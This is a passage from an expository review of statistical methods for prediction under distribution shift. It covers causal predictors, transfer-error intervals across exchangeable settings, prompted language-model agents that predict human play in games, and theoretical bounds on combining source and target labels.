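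Mild shifts less easily explain why the drop in accuracy was no smaller for causal features. If these features included every direct cause and the outcome's mechanism stayed the same, their relation to the outcome would not change. Accuracy could still fall if the new domain had more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Otherwise, the selected features must have missed some causes or the mechanism must have changed.

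Data on employment or health are likely to omit some causes, because many influences are hard to measure. A feature that is not a cause may then be useful because it carries information about an unrecorded cause. The selected features may also include some that are not causes. A *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that causal findings are difficult to validate with the data at hand.

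*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) offers a partial check, using Nastl and Hardt's lists of causal features for six datasets. On four of the datasets, an algorithm that looks for features with a stable relation to the outcome found more of the listed causes than a similar algorithm without this requirement. On a fifth, the two found equally many. The lists therefore seem to be somewhat related to stability, though six datasets are not many.

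The theorems also concern the worst possible shift in the other variables, which predictors based on direct causes protect against. Nastl and Hardt's results from 16 tasks can't show how bad that shift would be. Someone who expects shifts like those in the 16 tasks should use all the features. But if people have a reason to manipulate some of the inputs, as when loan applicants learn which details a lender checks, it may be worth using only the direct causes and giving up some accuracy to avoid a much larger loss.

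Drastic changes do favour causal predictors in simulations. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables, replaced one variable's mechanism with random values, and predicted each variable from the others. When training data were scarce, neural networks that used only direct causes did better than networks that used every other variable, especially in systems with few causal links. A model that infers a cause from the randomized variable makes errors, as in the earlier example of the organizer who decides who exercises. However, these systems had no hidden common causes, and the researchers could give some of the networks the correct causal graph, which is rarely possible with real data.

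### When no relation to the inputs is stable

If a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, there may be no set of inputs with a stable relation to the outcome. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give the example of panels of people who answer moral questions. The input is the text of a question, and the hidden factor is the moral outlook of the person who answers it. Suppose 90% of people who judge actions by their results would approve of a risky drug trial, but only 20% of people who follow fixed rules would. If 80% of a panel judge by results and the rest follow rules, 76% approve. If only 20% of another panel judge by results, 34% approve, even though the text of the question is the same.

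The prediction for a question x combines two parts:

P(y | x) = Σ P(u | x) · P(y | x, u),

where the sum runs over the possible outlooks u. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call the first factor abduction, because it infers who is likely to have answered, and the second deduction. They assume that only the first can change between domains. Data from the first panel show that 76% approve, but not how this figure divides into the two factors. If everyone had a 76% chance of approving, for example, the mix of outlooks would not matter. Each way of dividing the figure leads to a different range of possible targets.

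The method searches through these possibilities using the internal representation of a fixed, pretrained text or image model. It assumes that the hidden factor has a limited number of relevant values and that linear functions of the representation give both factors. A "representation transplant" is a linear change to the representation that alters what it implies about the hidden factor but preserves how the outcome depends on that factor. Causal Robust Optimization, described earlier, uses transplants to construct the targets on which it retrains the predictor. If every optimization step succeeds perfectly, it ends with the predictor with the lowest possible worst-case error.

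The new method reached 76% on the coloured digits, where six other methods scored around 10%. It was competitive with existing methods on PACS and OfficeHome, two collections of images in different styles, where the assumption of a stable second factor is only approximately true. The theory does not require a stable set of inputs or sources that reveal the hidden factor, but it still requires the outcome's mechanism to be the same in the target.

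## Guarantees from sampled settings and from a few target labels

The methods for finding stable predictors all assume that something about the outcome's mechanism carries over to the target. Two kinds of data can replace much of this assumption. With outcomes from many settings drawn at random from a population of settings, researchers can estimate how well a predictor usually does in another setting from that population. They can also test a predictor directly if they have even a few outcomes from the target.

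### Forecasting the error in a new setting

Economists often fit a model in one setting and use it in another. For example, they might study how news of a loan programme spreads through one Indian village, then predict how it will spread through another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, call the model's error in the new setting the transfer error. They assume that the settings are exchangeable, which means that nothing known in advance sets the new one apart from the rest. Settings drawn independently at random from one population meet this condition. The settings may still differ in any way, including how outcomes depend on inputs.

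Suppose we have outcomes from 44 settings and want to forecast the transfer error in a 45th.

1. Fit the model in each setting and test it in each of the other 43. This gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfer errors.
2. Sort the errors and drop the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.
3. Use the range of the remaining errors as the forecast interval.

To see why this works, take the upper limit. At least 95% of the 1,892 errors are at or below it. If we also had outcomes from the new setting, there would be 45 × 44 = 1,980 errors, and at least 0.95 × 1,892/1,980 = 90.8% of them would be at or below the limit, whichever setting was the new one. By exchangeability, the error we want to forecast is equally likely to be any of the 1,980, so it exceeds the limit at most 9.2% of the time. A longer argument handles both limits together and shows that the interval contains the new error with probability at least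 86%. In general, with n known settings, r of them used for training, and limits at the quantiles τ and 1 − τ, the probability is at least

(2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1).

The formula applies to any model, but it requires many settings. With two known games, such as the $20 and $5 dictator games, it can guarantee a probability of at most one in three.

### Economic models and algorithms on lottery choices

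Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of people who had valued lotteries. Each person named a certainty equivalent, the sure payment they considered as good as the lottery. The researchers compared two economic models with two general-purpose algorithms. The economic models were expected utility theory, in which people average the utilities of the prizes, and cumulative prospect theory, in which they also distort the probabilities. The algorithms were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries in the training data.

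Within a single group, both algorithms had lower errors than the economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, but prospect theory's error was on average only 6% higher than the random forest's. The economic models did better between groups, where the upper limits of the algorithms' 86% intervals were about twice as high as theirs. All the intervals overlapped, so an algorithm may still do better in a given transfer, but it risks a much larger error.

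The algorithms predicted well for new people but badly for new lotteries. Thirty of the groups, each from a different country, had valued almost exactly the same 28 lotteries, and among these groups the intervals for all the methods were about the same. When the researchers instead treated each lottery as a separate setting, the economic models had a larger advantage than before.

For example, suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this perfectly. For a lottery that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, the tree still predicts $3, although the lottery pays at least $10, while expected utility theory predicts about $10.90. In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same two prizes. When the random forest learned from one of these three groups, its error in other groups averaged about 5.5 times that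 of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when it learned from one of the other 41.

### Why the guarantee is not about one setting

The 86% describes how often the interval succeeds over random draws of both the training setting and the new one. Suppose one group in ten faces much larger prizes, and the interval fails for all of these groups and no others. It then covers 90% of settings, more than the guaranteed 86%. But a researcher who knows that the next group will face these larger prizes should expect the interval to fail.

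The method is consistent with the two-target argument. If half the settings in a population reverse the outcomes of the other half, the known settings will probably include both kinds, and the interval will be wide. The interval correctly shows that the error in the new setting could be very low or very high, but not which to expect.

Exchangeability can also fail because of how researchers choose their sites. Andrews and colleagues cite a series of energy conservation experiments whose locations had characteristics related to the size of the effect. They extend the method to a new setting from a different population, as long as no type of setting is more than Γ times as common or as rare there as in the original population. The interval becomes wider, and n + Γ² replaces n + 1 in the coverage formula. For the lottery data, the guaranteed coverage falls from 86% to 81% if Γ is 2 and to 56%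 if Γ is 5. Researchers still have to justify their choice of Γ without data from the new population.

### Manning and Horton's games

Manning and Horton used random sampling to test AI agents, which are copies of a language model with different prompts. They built the agents from a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player receives what they request, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one shekel less than the other. A player who doesn't think about the opponent might ask for 20. Someone who expects this asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on.

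In Arad and Rubinstein's 2012 data on 108 players, the most common requests were 17 and 18. Without special instructions, the language model GPT-4o requested 19 in 87% of runs. Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which describe how many steps ahead a player thinks, and found the mixture of these prompts whose requests best matched the human ones. A prompt to vary between one, two and three steps received 47% of the weight in that mixture.

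They then tested the mixture on two variants of the game with different payoffs. Its distance from human choices was 84% and 71% smaller than the unprompted model's. A mixture of prompts such as "You always pick 17" matched human choices in the original game perfectly but failed this test. In four more games, played by 955 new participants, the strategic agents' prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than the unprompted model's.

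Manning and Horton had picked those four games themselves, so the results can't support a statistical claim about other games. For the largest experiment, they therefore defined a family of 883,320 games in advance by varying six features, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one each. After exclusions, the analysis covered 4,249 people and 1,490 games. Manning and Horton had built the agents months earlier and did not adjust them.

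Two predictors are compared by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to a participant's actual choice, averaged within each game and then over games. The average for the strategic agents against the unprompted model was 0.43, so on average the agents gave e^0.43 = 1.54 times as much probability to what people did. They gave 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, in which people reply to a mix of less sophisticated players.

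These ratios partly reflect weak competitors. The agents gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as a uniform guess, which treats every available number as equally likely. The uniform guess therefore did better than all three competitors, and gave people's choices about 1.26 times as much probability as the unprompted model did. Still, 24% of participants chose the number to which the agents gave the highest probability, compared with about 9% expected from random guessing.

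### What the sampling supports

Because Manning and Horton sampled games at random, they can extend these averages, with confidence intervals, to all 883,320 games without assuming that the games share a mechanism or that the theory behind the prompts is right. This is the ordinary guarantee from held-out data, applied to whole games instead of single cases.

The number of games matters more than the number of players in each. Let A be the variance of the true score between games and V the variance between players of the same game. With n games and m players in each, the variance of the estimated average is

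A/n + V/(nm).

Dividing 4,500 players into 150 games of 30 instead of 1,500 games of three would make the first term ten times as large and leave the second unchanged.

But three players reveal very little about a particular game. The strategic agents predicted better than the unprompted model in 71.5% of the games, and we can't tell in how many of the others they were really worse and in how many they only looked worse by chance. The overall ratio of 1.54 doesn't settle this either, because agents that gave four times as much probability as the unprompted model in half the games and 0.6 times as much in the other half would have nearly the same ratio.

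The guarantee also stops at the edge of the family. The three-player public goods game is not in it, so the result doesn't tell us how well these agents would predict contributions there. Manning and Horton point out that a family can mix very different games, including public goods games, but someone would then have to run a random sample of them, and the result would again be an average. The participants were all users of one online platform, Prolific, so a different population might behave differently. (A mistake in removing duplicates also made some kinds of game a little more likely to be drawn. The results varied little between kinds of game, so this probably made no real difference.)

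### Using visible shifts to predict hidden ones

Sometimes researchers have outcomes from one setting and only inputs from another. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, asked whether the observed change in inputs can indicate how much the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. They analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites that ran the same experiment, they treated one as the source and tried to predict the average result at the other from its participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education.

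When covariate shift was assumed, the 95% prediction intervals adjusted for the recorded characteristics contained the target result less than 95% of the time. In some cases they did worse than intervals that ignored the shift, because they understated the remaining uncertainty.

The researchers then measured both kinds of shift on a common scale. Most of the experiments estimate the effect of a treatment, but the measures are easier to explain for an average response:

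- For the input shift, take the difference between the two sites' averages for each characteristic, divide it by the standard deviation in the source, and combine the results as a root mean square.
- For the shift in the relation, predict each target response with the relation learned in the source. Take the average gap between the actual and predicted responses, and divide it by the standard deviation of the prediction errors in the source.

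Suppose the target's participants are 0.3 standard deviations older and 0.4 standard deviations more educated. The input shift is then √((0.09 + 0.16)/2), or about 0.35. For most pairs of sites, the shift in the relation was no larger than the input shift. If that holds here and the source's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the target's average response should be within about 3.5 points of the prediction. In most of the experiments, intervals based on this limit contained the target result about 95% of the time or more, and they were much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst possible change.

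Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of random shifts. Laboratories that try to run the same experiment still differ in many small, accidental ways. If these differences are independent and don't favour any direction, they shift recorded and unrecorded characteristics by similar amounts relative to their usual variation. Researchers can then use the shift in the recorded characteristics to estimate how large the shift in the unrecorded ones is likely to be.

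This is an empirical regularity, and the two shifts don't have to be similar. If the same people play a dictator game and then a public goods game, their age and education don't change, but their behaviour may change a lot. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these replication projects, and say the model may fail if, for example, a study of students is followed by one of middle-aged people. The regularity also concerns averages. If half the participants respond more strongly than predicted and half more weakly, the average gap can be zero even though the individual predictions are poor.

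### Testing a predictor on a few target labels

With some labelled cases from the target, we can measure a predictor's error there without assuming anything about the source. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the error rate on n random target cases differs from the true rate by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

t = √(log(40)/2n).

With 100 labels, the margin is about 0.14, and with 1,000 it is about 0.04. The guarantee holds for every possible target, including both members of the pair that defeats any learner without labels. As with any held-out test, we have to fix the predictor before looking at the labels. If we use the same labels to choose among k predictors, 40k replaces 40 in the formula. For example, choosing among 1,000 candidate prompts with 100 labels raises the margin from 0.14 to 0.23.

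When errors are in dollars, we multiply the margin by the range of possible errors. In the public goods game, where contributions run from $0 to $5, we could estimate a prompt's average error to within $0.68 with 100 players, and to within $1.96 with a pilot session of a dozen. Even the pilot could be enough to choose between two prompts. Suppose one predicts $5, the other predicts $2.50, and all twelve players contribute $5. The first prompt's average error is then $2.50 lower, which is more than the $1.96 margin.

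Such tests can be cheap. Manning and Horton paid each participant in their largest experiment $0.50, plus a 1% chance of a bonus that averaged $23. At that rate, 100 players would cost about $73 before any platform fees. Labels are much harder to get when the outcome takes years to appear or the setting doesn't exist yet.

### Weighting source and target errors

We can also use target labels for training. A few of them are rarely enough to train a good predictor alone, while a large source sample may favour the wrong one. Ben-David and colleagues propose minimizing a weighted sum of the error rates in the two samples,

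α · (target error) + (1 − α) · (source error),

with α between 0 and 1. A larger α makes the result depend on fewer cases and so more on chance. A smaller α makes it depend more on how well the source represents the target. Without constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on how far the chosen predictor falls short of the best one for the target is

√( VC · (α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S) ) + (1 − α)·A.

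Here n_T and n_S are the numbers of labelled target and source cases, VC is the VC dimension, and A is the sum of half the divergence, λ, and a margin for error in estimating the divergence.

Suppose A is 0.715 and VC is 1,601, as in an illustration by Ben-David and colleagues. With 1,000 target labels, the best α is 0.72 for 1,000 source cases, 0.27 for 10,000, and 0.08 for 100,000. Even with 100,000 source cases, each target case counts about eight times as much as a source case.

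With unlimited source data, the bound becomes α·√(VC/n_T) + (1 − α)·A. This is linear in α, so it is lowest at α = 0 or α = 1. The learner should use only the source data if A is smaller than √(VC/n_T), and only the target data if A is larger. The two quantities are equal at n_T = VC/A², which is about 3,130 target labels here. With more target labels than that, the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data, however much there is.

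Ben-David and colleagues tested these predictions on the task of telling positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Clothing reviews were the target, and reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs, were the sources. The inputs were counts of 1,600 common words and word pairs. The bound, calculated without λ, was far too loose to predict the actual error, but the error followed the trends it predicted. The error was higher for more distant sources, and the best α increased with the number of target labels. The α that minimized the bound also gave a low error in practice. Adding reviews from a distant source stopped helping once there were enough target labels.

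### When source data keep their value

The rule for ignoring the source minimizes an upper bound, so it can discard useful data. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example with threshold predictors. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 2], target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the correct threshold is 0.5 in both. Half the divergence is 0.5, so the rule would ignore the source after four target labels. But a learner with a million source cases would locate the threshold almost exactly, and its target error would be close to zero.

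Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore measure how quickly the target error falls as the source error falls. A predictor's excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best predictor in the class. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which every predictor in the class satisfies

(target excess error)^ρ ≤ C · (source excess error)

for some constant C. In the example, ρ is 1 and C is 2, so halving the source excess also halves the limit on the target excess. If ρ is 2 and C is 1, a source excess of 1% allows a target excess of 10%, and getting the target excess down to 1% requires a source excess of 0.01%. This happens, for instance, when the source has few cases near the boundary between the two outcomes.

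They assume that the best predictor for the source is also best for the target. With noisy outcomes, and up to a constant factor, no learner can then guarantee a target excess error below

min{ (VC/n_S)^(1/2ρ), (VC/n_T)^(1/2) }.

If ρ is 2 and the VC dimension is 10, ten million source cases are about as informative as ten thousand target cases. The formula takes the smaller of the two terms, so a learner that used only the more informative dataset would do worse by at most a constant factor. It is usually unclear which dataset that is, but Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a learner can do about as well by choosing the predictor with the lowest target error among those with a low enough source error.

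Source data can be more useful than the same amount of target data when the source has more cases near the decision boundary or less noise in its outcomes, as laboratory measurements might.

### When the two datasets complement each other

Combining the datasets can help much more when several predictors do equally well in the source. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, analyse such problems, for example classifying photos in which both the animal and the background indicate the label. Suppose we have a million source photos and 100 labelled target photos. The best rule based on the animal's shape is wrong on 2% of photos in both domains. A rule based on the background is wrong on 2% in the source and 60% in the target.

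The target photos can be used to choose between the background rule and the shape rule, which the source photos can't, because the background rule makes about 60 mistakes on the 100 target photos and the shape rule about two. But 100 photos are too few to pick the best of many similar shape rules, so the source photos are used for that choice. Using both datasets gives a target error near 2%, which neither could ensure alone.

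Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the difference with two quantities. The weak modulus is the largest target excess error of any predictor with a low source excess error. Here it is 58 percentage points because of the background rule, and more source photos don't reduce it. The strong modulus discards predictors with a high target error, then takes the largest target excess error among the remaining ones with close to the lowest source error. They prove that the strong modulus is much smaller than the weak one for some problems, and that discarding predictors doesn't help with others. It never helps with linear regression with squared error.

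Common ways of combining the data can miss this gain. Each rule makes about 20,000 mistakes in the source, and the two totals can easily differ by 200 by chance. If we pool all the photos, the background rule's 58 extra mistakes in the target are therefore too few to matter. Fine-tuning, which trains a predictor on the source and then adjusts it on the target, works well in some problems but not all.

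*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) studies cases where the boundary between outcomes has a different angle in the source and the target. It shows that a method with one suitable overall weight can achieve the best possible rate in these cases, even if the learner doesn't know the difference in angle.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's method keeps every predictor that the target labels can't rule out and uses the source data to choose among them. They prove that it comes close to the best possible rate in both kinds of problem, without requiring advance information about how the domains are related. Even when the source data is misleading, the method's guarantee is never much worse than that of training on the target labels alone. The method is mostly theoretical so far because keeping track of all the remaining predictors is hard for most classes. For linear regression, though, it reduces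 to an optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently.
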